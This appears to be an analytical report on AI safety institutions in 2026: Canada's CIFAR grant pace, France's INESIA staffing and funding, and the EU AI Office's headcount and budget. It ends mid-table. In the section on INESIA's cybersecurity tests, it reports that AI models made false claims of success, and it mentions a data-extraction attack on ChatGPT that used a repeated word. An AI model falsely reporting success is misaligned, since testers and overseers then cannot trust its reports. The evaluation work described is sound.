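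Canada and the UK renewed their wider partnership on 13 October 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) promises cooperation on security standards and regular exchanges about the most advanced models and how to evaluate them. The two countries will also share more information, with sensitive reports going through the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That could help Canada learn about dangerous capabilities that developers and governments don't discuss in public.

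The statement announces no new funding. It mentions "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, although the two governments had already agreed in 2024 to make secondments easier. More than two years later, exchanges still seem to be at the planning stage.

### Why the money has moved slowly

In January 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the programme had awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, about 9% of C$27 million. CIFAR's agreement runs for less than five years, and almost 14 months of it had passed by the end of 2025. At an even rate, CIFAR would have awarded about C$7 million, or 26%, by then.

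The C$2.4 million is the amount committed to researchers, not the amount paid. Ten grants of C$100,000 and two of C$700,000 add up to that total, so it includes the networks' second year and, apparently, the part of the Pidgin network that the International Development Research Centre pays for. If CIFAR pays each project one year in advance, researchers had received at most C$1.7 million by December 2025. Counting multi-year grants in full overstates first-year spending, so it can't explain the low percentage.

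Start-up time explains much more. CIFAR had to find directors and form a council before it could choose projects, and the first awards came seven months after the agreement began. The networks took longer, with a call in March 2025 and an announcement in November. The national institutes also had to hire. Lefaivre Škopac (2026) wrote in *Amii Trust & Safety* that Amii spent 2025 building a five-person safety team and would move "into execution" in 2026.

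But start-up time can't explain the slow pace of awards in 2026. The February and March awards brought the total to between C$4.06 million and C$4.18 million, about 15% of the C$27 million. CIFAR's *AI and Society* news page lists no newer AI safety awards, so there may have been none since. By early December 2026, 47% of the agreement's term had passed.

CIFAR may be keeping money for later calls. Memorial University lists a Solution Networks call with an April 2026 deadline, though CIFAR's page shows only the one that closed in April 2025. But CIFAR funded more Catalyst Projects than planned in both rounds, which doesn't suggest that it was saving money. A new two-year project would also have to start by about the end of March 2027 if grants must end with the agreement in March 2029.

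Administrative costs are too small to explain the gap. Davidson's summary of the year gives no figure for them, but even at 10% they would come to only C$2.7 million over the whole term, or about C$600,000 a year.

Apart from the slow start, the most likely explanation is that the C$2.4 million excludes the subsidies to the three national institutes, which also come from CIFAR's share. Davidson's summary mentions Mila's work on companion chatbots and a Vector Institute study of 11 leading models, neither of which is among the 12 grants. If CIFAR paid for five people at each institute, at C$150,000 each, it would spend C$2.25 million a year, nearly as much as all the 2025 grants.

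Over four years, those teams would cost C$9 million. Subtracting that and 10% for administration would leave C$15.3 million for grants, of which CIFAR has announced about 27%. On these assumptions, the programme is still behind an even pace, but by much less than it appears from the 9% figure.

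## How France staffs INESIA from existing agencies

INESIA has no payroll or dedicated budget and cannot make grants in its own name. Its staff belong to four other public bodies. Anyone can trace a CIFAR grant from the announcement to a named professor, but INESIA has no comparable record, so the best evidence of how much its staff do for it is the work they have published.

### An institute that cannot hire

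INESIA has no legal personality, so every engineer who tests a model for it is employed by another body. Inria (the computer science institute) and LNE (the testing laboratory) are public establishments that hire in their own name. ANSSI (the cybersecurity agency) and PEReN (the centre of expertise on digital regulation) are central government services whose staff work for the state.

According to Campus France, the government created INESIA to bring together organisations that already specialised in the field. INESIA is therefore closer to a joint programme with a steering group than to an agency.

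INESIA cannot buy computing time or sign a confidentiality agreement with a company willing to show it an unreleased model, so one of its members or a ministry has to do so. If a private laboratory offers one of the testers a better salary, only the tester's own employer can make a counteroffer.

INESIA has no posts of its own, so France cannot redeploy staff to it as the European Commission does with the AI Office. Contributors can work on INESIA full time only if their own employer frees them from other duties.

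### Who steers and who does the work

Two parts of the administration lead INESIA. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), in the economy ministry, is responsible for industry and the digital economy. One INESIA member, ANSSI, comes under the SGDSN, and another, PEReN, works from the economy ministry. Inria and LNE have their own management, so the SGDSN and DGE probably have to negotiate more for those bodies' time than for ANSSI's or PEReN's.

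ANSSI's main job is to protect the state and critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, so it knows how attackers break into computer systems. PEReN supplies data analysis and software to the authorities that regulate digital platforms. LNE has the longest record of testing AI. By its own count, it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations in over 15 years, covering systems that process language or images or control robots. Most of those systems were probably much narrower than today's chatbots, but the basic skill of designing a fair and repeatable test still applies.

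Inria's task is to lead a research programme on evaluation and involve scientists from across France. It also has practical experience of testing systems from the outside. Since 2020, its RegalIA project has developed tools to detect how the algorithms of companies such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. The project works with PEReN, and public authorities, including the national audit court, have used its expertise. Testers of commercial AI models are in a similar position, because they can often see only a model's inputs and outputs.

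When INESIA launched in January 2025, its four member bodies had worked together on evaluation for more than a year, according to Fabien Le Voyer of Inria. Inria had already had separate agreements with each of the other three for several years, which put it at the centre of the group before the launch.

INESIA's launch gave its member agencies a common strategy and two leaders. None of them has described a rule for dividing the work or a minimum number of days that each must contribute. Their joint projects suggest that they form a new team for each subject. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a report on cybersecurity in December 2026 without LNE. For the Paris summit in February 2025, Inria and LNE prepared a public ranking of how well language models perform in French, together with the government's AI coordinator, the AI company Hugging Face and GENCI, which provides supercomputers for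 French research.

### How many people this involves

The members' accounts of INESIA give no headcount. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, a report on the institute's scientific day in December 2026, describes the group as "researchers and engineers" from the four bodies. ANSSI doesn't say how many come from each body or how they divide their time.

The total staff of the four bodies would show how large a pool INESIA can draw on, but it would greatly overstate INESIA's own size because most of those people do other work. Inria's AI researchers, for example, include a team in Rennes that designs energy-efficient processors and one in Bordeaux that studies how pupils use chatbots. The total would also leave out some contributors. Le Voyer mentioned that colleagues from universities and other research organisations had helped to prepare the research programme.

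Even a list of names would not show how much time each person spent on INESIA. If each of the four members assigned ten people, an announcement could truthfully mention 40 experts whether they worked on it full time or one day a week. At one day a week, they would do the work of eight full-time staff.

INESIA's published work allows only a very rough guess at how many people it has. Its teams have covered several subjects and run some elaborate experiments, which would be hard for five or six people to do. But the same output could come from 15 people working full time or from 60 each spending a quarter of their time on it.

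### From three missions to four subjects

INESIA's three original missions go well beyond security. For example, it promised test protocols for the AI Act that would cover Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems.

The work that the institute presented on 7 December 2026 is narrower. ANSSI lists four subjects, all of which concern national security.

| Subject | What the researchers measure | Publication announced by ANSSI |
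|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Whether models can contribute to an attack on a computer system | Technical report by ANSSI, Inria and PEReN |
| AI agents | Same description as for cybersecurity | None specifically on agents |
| Chemical, biological and similar risks | Sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry that models share | None |
| Manipulation of information | How models respond to the narratives in public debate | None |

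The description of the work on agents is probably a copying error. ANSSI says elsewhere that it uses the results in its security advice, including advice on deploying agents, so there must be some separate work on agents. The lack of a report on biology and chemistry may be deliberate, since a detailed account of which models reveal dangerous knowledge could help people misuse it.

The focus on security may arise partly because ANSSI, a cybersecurity agency, would naturally report the results that concern it. The event's title, "Evaluation and security of AI", was broader, and ANSSI also notes that the work supports the application of the AI Act. But the four subjects don't include measures and protocols for ordinary high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. LNE, the member with the most experience of such testing, is also missing from the main publication.

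### What the members have published

The cybersecurity report is the most substantial result so far. ANSSI explains that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematics and carry out complex technical tasks, which could also help defenders find vulnerabilities quickly. The experiments covered flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, a forged signature and a replica of a road tunnel. According to Boero (2026), in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, AI models took control of the tunnel's fans. But the models' output also included false reports of success, and Boero concludes that they impressed as often as they stumbled.

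These false reports make testing more labour-intensive. Testers have to confirm each reported break-in, either by hand or with a program that checks the system's state, or they would overestimate the danger. The tunnel tests also required people who understand industrial equipment, a skill more common in a cybersecurity agency than in an AI laboratory, so borrowing staff from several agencies makes sense for this kind of work.

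On the same day, three of INESIA's members released PANAME, an open-source tool that tests whether an AI model has retained personal data. Models can memorise parts of their training text, and an attacker may be able to extract it. ChatGPT once released such data when made to repeat the word "poem" (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). Companies and regulators could use the tool to check a model before it goes into service.

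Whether PANAME counts as INESIA's work is debatable. Inria, ANSSI and PEReN published the tool with the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which is not a member of INESIA. It fits INESIA's mission of supporting regulation, but the four bodies might well have built it without INESIA. The same doubt applies to much of the members' joint work, which makes INESIA's own contribution hard to isolate.

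Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, treats the December publications as the institute's first. They came a little over 22 months after its launch. But some joint work appeared much earlier. Inria said it had contributed through INESIA to a report on AI's cybersecurity risks for the Paris summit, which took place less than two weeks after the launch. Most of the work on that report must have taken place before INESIA officially existed.

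The institute's other early activity was joint testing with its counterparts abroad. According to Le Voyer, institutes in several countries apply the same benchmarks to a set of models, then interpret the results together, which helps them notice biases that look different across cultures. He did not say which tests the French staff ran or how many took part. The SGDSN has since published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a paper in English on where the world's evaluators agree and what they still dispute.

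For 2027, INESIA plans to strengthen its evaluation methods and cooperate more closely with institutes abroad and other evaluators in France. It also plans to follow up the diagnosis of incidents and develop French expertise in adversarial methods, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. ANSSI's summary of these plans sets no targets and mentions no extra staff. Incident work will be the hardest for borrowed engineers to fit around their other jobs, because incidents can't be scheduled.

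### Whether borrowed staff are enough

Le Voyer defends the model mainly by citing the partnerships that already existed. The members could adopt a common strategy at once, without waiting for the state to create an agency, appoint its management and find an office. INESIA was therefore ready to represent France in the international network when the Paris summit opened. This mattered to the government, which Boursorama reported wants influence over AI safety even though France is far behind the United States and China in building models. The 22 months that passed before the December publications weaken the argument that this model is faster, but a new agency might have spent much of that time recruiting.

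Expertise is a better argument for relying on existing agencies. A new agency could not quickly have acquired LNE's 15 years of testing experience or ANSSI's knowledge of attacks, and it would have competed with both for the same engineers. Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, argued that research teams around the world were studying evaluation without any organised effort, while new models came out every month. He considered a public institute like Inria neutral enough to work with everyone involved. Jean Ponce, a computer scientist at the École normale supérieure in Paris, made a related point about public research in general at a parliamentary hearing in April 2026. He said that long-term research was not industry's role, because industry aims to make money (Assemblée nationale, *Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA ? »*, 2026).

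Public criticism of INESIA's structure is hard to find, but some of its supporters' remarks point to weaknesses. Ponce also told the hearing that large language models require enormous computing capacity, which academic laboratories struggle to obtain. INESIA cannot buy this capacity itself. If new models come out every month, as Alahari said, the institute also needs people who can start testing at short notice. Its leaders can ask the members to recruit such people, and Inria may be able to do so with the €13.5 million evaluation programme reported in LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). But each member decides whom it hires and what other work those people do.

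INESIA's members all have other priorities. In the week of the scientific day, ANSSI's website carried an alert about a vulnerability in Microsoft Exchange Server, email software that many organisations use. Different people may handle such alerts and test AI models, but the agency has to divide its posts between the two kinds of work. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy chief executive for science, told the same hearing that Inria now coordinates the research and higher education part of the national AI strategy as well as doing its own research.

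LNE has a different problem, a possible conflict of interest. It offers companies services to help them meet the AI Act's requirements, and through INESIA it also supports the authorities that apply the act. The two roles can be compatible, because both depend on sound tests, but a laboratory that earns money from a company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. LNE does not explain how it would keep the roles apart in its description of its work for INESIA.

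It is also unclear who is accountable for the institute as a whole. Inria, LNE and ANSSI name no director in their accounts of it. If an evaluation came out late or turned out to be wrong, members of parliament could question the SGDSN, the DGE or the agencies that did the work, and each could blame the others. The two leaders, the SGDSN and the DGE, might also disagree. If testers found that a French company's model gave out dangerous information about chemistry, the SGDSN would have good reason to want a public warning, while the DGE might worry about the company's sales. INESIA has no published procedure for settling such a disagreement.

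## What money reaches AI evaluation in France

INESIA started without a budget of its own and doesn't appear to have received one since. Public money still reaches AI evaluation in France through a research programme at Inria and the ordinary budgets of INESIA's member agencies. Only the research programme has a published amount, €13.5 million.

### Looking for a budget line

In its 2025 dossier, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle called INESIA a first in Europe. That is true only if "Europe" means the EU, because the UK had launched its institute 15 months earlier. The French government, unlike the British one, gave no funding figure for its institute. The closest thing to a funding statement was LNE's remark about support from France 2030.

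In the 2026 budget, the closest visible amount to funding for INESIA is the budget of the SGDSN, the security secretariat that co-leads it. According to an opinion on the 2026 budget from the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, the SGDSN has €318 million to pay out that year, an increase of €23 million. This money also covers ANSSI and is meant to strengthen cybersecurity, protection against foreign interference online and support for the intelligence services. Two of INESIA's four subjects, cybersecurity and the manipulation of information, overlap with these aims, so some of the increase may have helped INESIA's testers. But most of it could equally have gone to everyday cyber defence.

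The government presented the 2027 budget bill on 1 October 2026. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, reported that it has no article devoted to AI. The bill could still fund AI evaluation without mentioning AI in its articles, because French budgets authorise spending by broad "missions" and programmes that each cover many activities.

France's public finances make a new budget line unlikely. The Sénat's *Projet de loi de finances pour 2027*, the version of the bill before the upper house, forecasts a public deficit of 5% of GDP in 2027 and a debt of almost 122%. This gives the government an obvious reason to prefer an institute made up of people it already pays.

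### Inria's €13.5 million programme

Inria announced its evaluation programme on 22 September 2026. According to LaLIST, the programme will assess the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. The money comes from France 2030, and Inria runs the programme as part of its national mission to organise digital research.

The programme is probably the one INESIA's members had been preparing since 2025. Fabien Le Voyer of Inria mentioned such a programme that year, and the announcement calls this one a scientific roadmap for the "evaluation and security" of AI, words that also appear in INESIA's name. However, LaLIST's notice doesn't mention INESIA, and the institute could not hold the money itself. ANSSI, LNE and PEReN may therefore get none of it unless Inria makes them partners.

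If this is the France 2030 support that LNE referred to in February 2025, it took about 19 months to become a programme.

The yearly amount depends on the programme's duration, which LaLIST doesn't give. For comparison, France's main AI research programme has €73 million over six years, from 2023 to 2029, or about €12 million a year, according to CNRS's *Unleashing breakthrough technologies in artificial intelligence*. Safer AI is one of its aims, alongside AI that is fairer and uses fewer resources.

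If the evaluation programme also ran for six years, it would have €2.25 million a year. At an assumed €100,000 per researcher, that would pay for about 22 people and no computing. The same total spread over three years would pay for 45. Either number would be a real addition to a small field. In June 2026, the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement and Inria announced almost twice as much, €25 million, for a new research programme on reducing the environmental footprint of digital technology (*France 2030 : lancement d'un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable*, 2026).

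Research money also suits INESIA's work on evaluation methods better than the incident work that ANSSI lists among the institute's plans. A grant can fund a doctoral student for three years to improve a method, but it is a poor way to keep someone available for incidents.

### Two larger announcements in 2026

On 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised an extra €655 million for AI, also from France 2030. Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026) reported that the money would support infrastructure, computing capacity, research, companies and industrial sectors. Lecornu did not mention evaluation. Boero could not clearly find the €655 million in the 2027 budget bill either, so even the main recipients may not know when they will receive it.

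The announcement could still affect evaluation indirectly. Extra public computing capacity would help Inria's researchers if they got access to it. Lecornu also promised an AI assistant for about a million civil servants, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). Someone will have to check that this assistant is accurate and doesn't leak confidential information, and INESIA's members are obvious candidates. That would give them more work but not necessarily more staff.

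The second announcement concerned cybersecurity. Lecornu had promised €200 million in April 2026, and the economy ministry explained on 4 December how the state would use it. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : 130 M€ fléchés vers l'IA défensive* (2026), €130 million will go to AI for cyber defence and €70 million to secure technologies and the resilience of French suppliers. The AI money will help build largely automated centres that detect and respond to attacks. It will also pay for continuous audits of government systems exposed to the internet and for tools that search software for vulnerabilities.

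These plans include better security evaluation, but of software in general. The state wants AI tools that find flaws in programs, whereas INESIA's testers look for dangerous abilities in AI models. The work overlaps, because a system that finds flaws in the Linux kernel for a defender has much the same abilities as the models that ANSSI, Inria and PEReN tested for their December report. Engineers paid from the €130 million could therefore learn things useful to INESIA.

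Neither the €655 million nor the €200 million is known to include money for INESIA's members to evaluate AI models.

| Source of money | Amount | Connection with AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Inria's evaluation programme | €13.5 million, launched in September 2026 | Its whole purpose |
| National AI research programme | €73 million, 2023–2029 | Safer AI is one of several aims |
| SGDSN budget | €318 million in 2026 | Pays for ANSSI, whose staff do some of INESIA's work |
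| France 2030 money for AI | €655 million, announced in June 2026 | Research is one of the stated uses |
| France 2030 money for cybersecurity | €200 million, detailed in December 2026 | Pays for AI tools that test software |

### What advisers and auditors recommended

France could have set up a separate public authority, as Rignell proposed in *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, written for the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank. Rignell argued for it partly because AI was progressing exponentially and because AI systems with internet access can act on the outside world by themselves. Such an authority would normally have its own posts and its own budget, and INESIA has neither.

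Boero reports that France is getting a dedicated AI authority after all, called ARIANE. It could become a customer for INESIA's tests, or it could compete with INESIA's four member bodies for engineers.

According to the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the government's AI commission, which reported in 2024, wanted a €10 billion fund to invest in the sector. The state rejected that fund but plans to put the same amount into AI by 2029 through Bpifrance, the public investment bank. That is about 740 times the budget of Inria's evaluation programme. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since an investment bank hopes to get its money back, but it gives an idea of the government's priorities.

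The auditors were fairly positive about France's work on trustworthy AI, crediting the first two phases of the national strategy, from 2018 to 2025, with many measures to promote it and with progress on evaluation and security. They also saw the French public's wariness of AI as a practical reason to continue. In a poll they cite, 64% of French respondents had negative feelings about AI, compared with 54% in Germany and 50% in Italy. The auditors argued that evaluation and security affect how widely people use AI, and that France needs a strategy to influence international AI standards.

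The study makes only a brief recommendation on INESIA, that the state should turn initiatives such as the institute into something concrete. The same sentence mentions the declarations from the Paris summit. This may seem harsh, but most of the fieldwork took place between March and May 2025, when INESIA was one to four months old. The institute's publications of December 2026 partly answer the criticism. The recommendation does not specify an amount of funding.

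The auditors' findings on spending are more worrying for Inria's programme. The state planned to spend €1.1 billion on its AI strategy from 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced. By 30 June 2025, five-sixths of the way through that period, it had used only 35% of the money, because most schemes had started slowly. In 2023, the government cut the budget of IA Booster, a scheme to help companies adopt AI, from €25 million to €10 million, and €7.5 million had reached the beneficiaries by mid-2025. Inria's €13.5 million could also shrink or arrive late, but the programme is too new to tell.

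The auditors also wanted the state to rely less on calls for projects and to tell universities and research organisations several years ahead what funding they can expect. This advice suits evaluation especially well because developers will keep releasing models after any fixed programme ends, and experienced testers who leave when the money runs out are hard to replace.

### What a cost inside other budgets can show

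INESIA has no budget, but it still costs the state money. If its members together gave it the equivalent of 20 full-time engineers at €100,000 each, that would cost €2 million a year. Even if all 20 worked for ANSSI, their cost would be only 0.6% of the SGDSN's funding for 2026, and nobody could spot it in the total. If ANSSI then moved ten of them to deal with a wave of cyberattacks, INESIA would lose half its workforce and no published figure would change.

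The salaries of those 20 engineers come to €2 million, but if the agencies already employed all of them before the launch, INESIA added almost nothing to public spending. Instead, the state gave up whatever other work they would have done. On the other hand, crediting INESIA with everything its members do would overstate its effect. LNE, for example, was testing AI long before the institute opened and would presumably have continued without it.

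INESIA's lack of a budget therefore doesn't prove that France does little evaluation. Skilled, paid people spent a good deal of time on the road tunnel and Linux experiments. The member bodies' large budgets don't prove that France does a lot of evaluation, and they are too high to be a useful upper limit on its cost. Inria's programme gives a better indication of the money planned for research, but it leaves out the testing that ANSSI, LNE and PEReN do with their own staff.

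INESIA has no budget line of its own, so its leaders can't count on a given sum for next year, and members of parliament who want to protect the institute have no specific item to defend. A member agency can reduce its contribution without any public decision. The arrangement has one advantage, which is that a finance minister looking for savings can't simply delete INESIA's line from the budget.

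Outsiders are unlikely to be able to work out INESIA's true cost from the accounts. The auditors found gaps in how the state had tracked even the €1.3 billion it spent on the first phase of its AI strategy, which is probably hundreds of times INESIA's annual cost. The four members could provide a usable figure much more easily if each published how many full-time equivalents it had assigned to INESIA during the year and how much it had spent on computing for the tests.

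## The EU AI Office's hiring targets, headcount and budget

The AI Office is a directorate of the European Commission with its own staff, so its headcount is easier to establish than that of INESIA, whose staff are employed by other bodies. The Commission has published several totals since setting up the office, most recently more than 140 people in June 2026. Only about half of them work in the units that enforce the AI Act. The office's budget is much harder to establish than its headcount.

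### Hiring targets

The first target dates from December 2023, when the EU's legislators reached political agreement on the AI Act. According to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), the Commission promised 80 additional staff to implement the law. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, followed the act for his political group as a shadow rapporteur. The plan in early 2024 was for an office of about 100 people, with 80 new hires and 20 people moved from elsewhere in the Commission.

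By May 2024 the target had risen to more than 140 staff. After the Commission gave details of the office's structure, the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have this many when it began work on 16 June. The office was still far smaller at the end of the year, so 140 was probably the size the Commission wanted it to reach eventually.

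In autumn 2025, the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160.

Two later figures cover only part of the office. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) and estimated that the office's new duties under them would take 53 full-time equivalents. In July 2026, the Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 jobs in the two enforcement units.

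| Date | Target | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 100 | Commission plan | Whole office: 80 new hires and 20 people moved internally |
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Commission, reported by the Law Society Gazette | Whole office |
| Autumn 2025 | About 160 by the end of 2025 | AI Office, reported by Transformer | Whole office: 125 or more existing staff and 35 new ones |
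| November 2025 | 53 | European Commission | New duties only: 38 additional staff and 15 existing ones |
| July 2026 | About 40 during 2027 | European Commission | Contract jobs in the two enforcement units |

Adding these figures would give far too large a total. The 53 include 15 people the office already employed, and the 40 jobs are probably the other 38, rounded up.

### Headcount since 2024

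In December 2024, Voss counted around 85 staff, only about 30 of them working specifically on implementing the AI Act. The total was fairly close to the early plan of 100, but fewer than half of the 80 people promised for the act were working on it. Voss thought the Commission had spread the extra posts across the whole office, including its work on international coordination and on AI for social purposes. He was campaigning for a much bigger office, and his count of 30 may leave out people who spent part of their time on the law, but every later total also combines enforcement staff with others.

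The office passed 100 by mid-2025. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, an article on the EU's open data portal, described a team of more than 100 experts one year after the launch. The figure of more than 125 followed in the autumn. The most recent total comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, who gave it in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. The office had more than 140 staff, as reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office ...*

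| Date | Headcount | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Around 85 | Voss | Whole office, with about 30 on the AI Act |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | data.europa.eu | "Experts" across the office |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Transformer | Whole office |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Virkkunen, reported by Pisonero Hernández | Whole office |

The office therefore took about two years to reach the size announced in May 2024. It also appears to have missed its target of 160 staff by the end of 2025, since Virkkunen is unlikely to have said "more than 140" six months later if the office had 160. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because most of the official totals are minimums, and "more than 125" could mean 126 or 138.

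The European Commission's web page about the office still gives the older figure of more than 125 staff. The page also mentions the political agreement of 7 May 2026 on the Digital Omnibus, so someone evidently updated it without changing the headcount. Virkkunen's reply is the better source for mid-2026 because she was answering a direct question about staffing.

### Who does what in the six units

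The Commission has not published a full breakdown of the staff by unit, but a partial one can be worked out from figures given in the summer of 2026. Two of the six units, AI Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, do most of the enforcement and had 71 people between them around the start of August, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, a Cyprus News Agency story in Politis. If the whole office had about 140 people, around 70 were left for the other four units, the two senior advisers and management.

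| Unit | Staff in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Regulation and Compliance | About 30 to 35 |
| AI Safety | 36 to just over 40 |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | About 70, shared with the three units below, the advisers and management |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | See above |
| AI for Societal Good | See above |
| AI in Health and Life Science | See above |

The range for AI Safety comes from two counts. Virkkunen's reply put the unit at over 40, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36. Subtracting each number from 71 gives the range for AI Regulation and Compliance. The two counts may differ because people left between June and July, or because one includes trainees or staff on loan.

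The other four units mostly promote AI. The office's projects include the Apply AI Strategy, which encourages companies, especially smaller ones, to adopt AI, and GenAI4EU, which supports new uses of generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and in government. Promotion and enforcement overlap somewhat, because the AI Act itself provides for some support for innovation. For example, the office helps companies use regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out AI systems under supervision.

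Most of the office's growth since Voss made his count has gone to enforcement. The office grew by about 55 people between December 2024 and the summer of 2026. If the 30 people he counted correspond roughly to the two enforcement units, those units account for about 40 of the 55, and their share of the office rose from about a third to a half. The 71 people now in the units are still fewer than the 80 additional people promised in 2023, and some of the 71 were already working on the law then.

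### How the Digital Omnibus added to the work

The AI Office was originally responsible mainly for general-purpose AI models. The Digital Omnibus also gives it sole responsibility for many AI systems, which are products that use a trained model, such as chatbots or tools for sorting job applications.

The proposal assigned two groups of AI systems to the office. The first consists of systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, except products covered by certain EU product safety laws. The second consists of systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms or search engines, regardless of who developed the model. The EU already regulates these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act.

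If a bank builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model, the authority in the bank's own country supervises the chatbot. If the model's developer sells a similar chatbot directly, the AI Office supervises that one. ChatGPT appears to fall under the AI Office's supervision on two grounds, because OpenAI develops both the product and the model, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, as Uuk (2026) mentions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

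The European Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026). The negotiations did not change the division of responsibilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, published on 31 July, describes the same two groups of systems as the office's responsibility.

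The new duties involve a lot of skilled work. In the proposal, the Commission expected staff to examine documentation, training data and sometimes the source code of high-risk systems. They would also supervise tests in real-world conditions, respond to serious incidents, handle complaints and impose penalties. The office would be responsible for the independent assessments that some high-risk systems need before they go on sale, although it could pass the testing to approved outside bodies. It would also run an EU-level sandbox from 2028.

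In return, national authorities have less to do. The Commission argued that companies would deal with one regulator instead of several, and that member states were struggling to find specialists for their own authorities. Concentrating the experts in Brussels could well be more efficient, but a staff shortage in that one office would affect the supervision of the same products in all 27 countries.

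The Digital Omnibus also gave the office some extra time by postponing the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. But the transparency rules, which require chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine, took effect on 2 August 2026, and the office began enforcing the bans on certain harmful uses of AI the same day.

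### The 53 posts

In a financial statement attached to its proposal, the Commission estimated that the new duties would require 53 full-time equivalents, a measure that counts two half-time workers as one. The office could find 15 of the 53 among its existing staff. The Commission said it could not move more because its staff were already fully occupied with implementing the AI Act.

| Staff for the new duties | Number | How the office would fill the posts |
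|---|---|---|
| Contract staff with legal and procedural expertise | 5 | Redeployment |
| Officials | 5 | Redeployment |
| Contract staff for the EU-level sandbox | 3 | Redeployment, with the sandbox fully running in 2028 |
| IT and administrative staff | 2 | Redeployment |
| Additional external staff | 38 | New money for posts from the Digital Europe Programme |
| Total | 53 | |

In EU budgeting, "external staff" are people who work inside the Commission but are not permanent officials or temporary staff. The term mainly covers contract agents and national experts on loan from member states, and does not include consultants.

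MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the office planned to hire 53 additional people. The correct figure is 38, which appears in both the main text and the staffing table of the financial statement. One of the statement's footnotes may have contributed to the confusion because it describes 48 posts as additional, but those 48 are all the external staff among the 53, including the ten to be redeployed.

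It is difficult to judge whether 53 is the right number because the Commission's financial statement contains no forecast of how many AI systems the office will supervise, even though the Commission chose that figure as an indicator of progress. Without a forecast, nobody outside the Commission can work out how many systems each person would have to supervise.

### What the 38 announced in July 2026 are

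Two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, the Associated Press reported that the EU was introducing a new team in Brussels to regulate AI companies. According to the version published by ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), the office was expanding "with an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring them. Readers could easily take this to mean that 38 new inspectors were about to start work.

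The 38 are almost certainly the additional posts from the Digital Omnibus, and most or all of them were still empty. The number and purpose are the same. They are unlikely to be redeployed officials, since the Commission planned to move only five officials and ten other staff. They also do not seem to form a separate team. The Commission's announcement that day did not mention a new team or 38 people, and its call for applications places the new jobs mainly in the two existing enforcement units.

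The timing of the recruitment also supports this reading. According to the July 2026 call, about 40 jobs were expected to become available "over the year 2027", and candidates had until 8 September 2026 to express interest. In another vacancy notice from the same month, the European Commission (2026) sought an administrative assistant whose tasks could include helping to organise recruitment for the new enforcement work. The office would have needed this help less if it had just hired 38 people for that work.

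The 38 and the 40 are probably the same group of new staff, whose hiring slipped from the middle of 2026 to 2027. The legislators reached agreement only in May, and the Commission had little reason to fill posts for duties that were not yet law. The figures could refer to two separate groups, because the financial statement included six months' pay for the new staff in 2026, but the office would then be gaining almost 80 people for its new duties, about twice as many as the Commission had asked for.

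As of early December 2026, the latest official total is still more than 140 staff. It would be wrong to add the 38 posts to that figure. If the office fills them all and replaces everyone who leaves, it could have about 180 staff by the end of 2027.

### Where the money comes from

The AI Office has no separate budget within the Commission's digital department, and it started with no additional funding in the EU's long-term budget for 2021–2027. Under the founding decision, the Commission pays the Office's officials from its administrative budget and covers the Office's other costs through the Digital Europe Programme.

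The Digital Omnibus continues this arrangement. The Commission planned to take the money for 2026 from the programme's administrative funds and most of the money for 2027 from its funds for artificial intelligence. It justified this on the grounds that the amendments would help to speed up the development and use of AI in Europe, one of the programme's aims. In practice, a larger budget for enforcement leaves a little less for AI projects. The sums are in millions of euros:

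| Cost of the new duties | 2026 | 2027 | After 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
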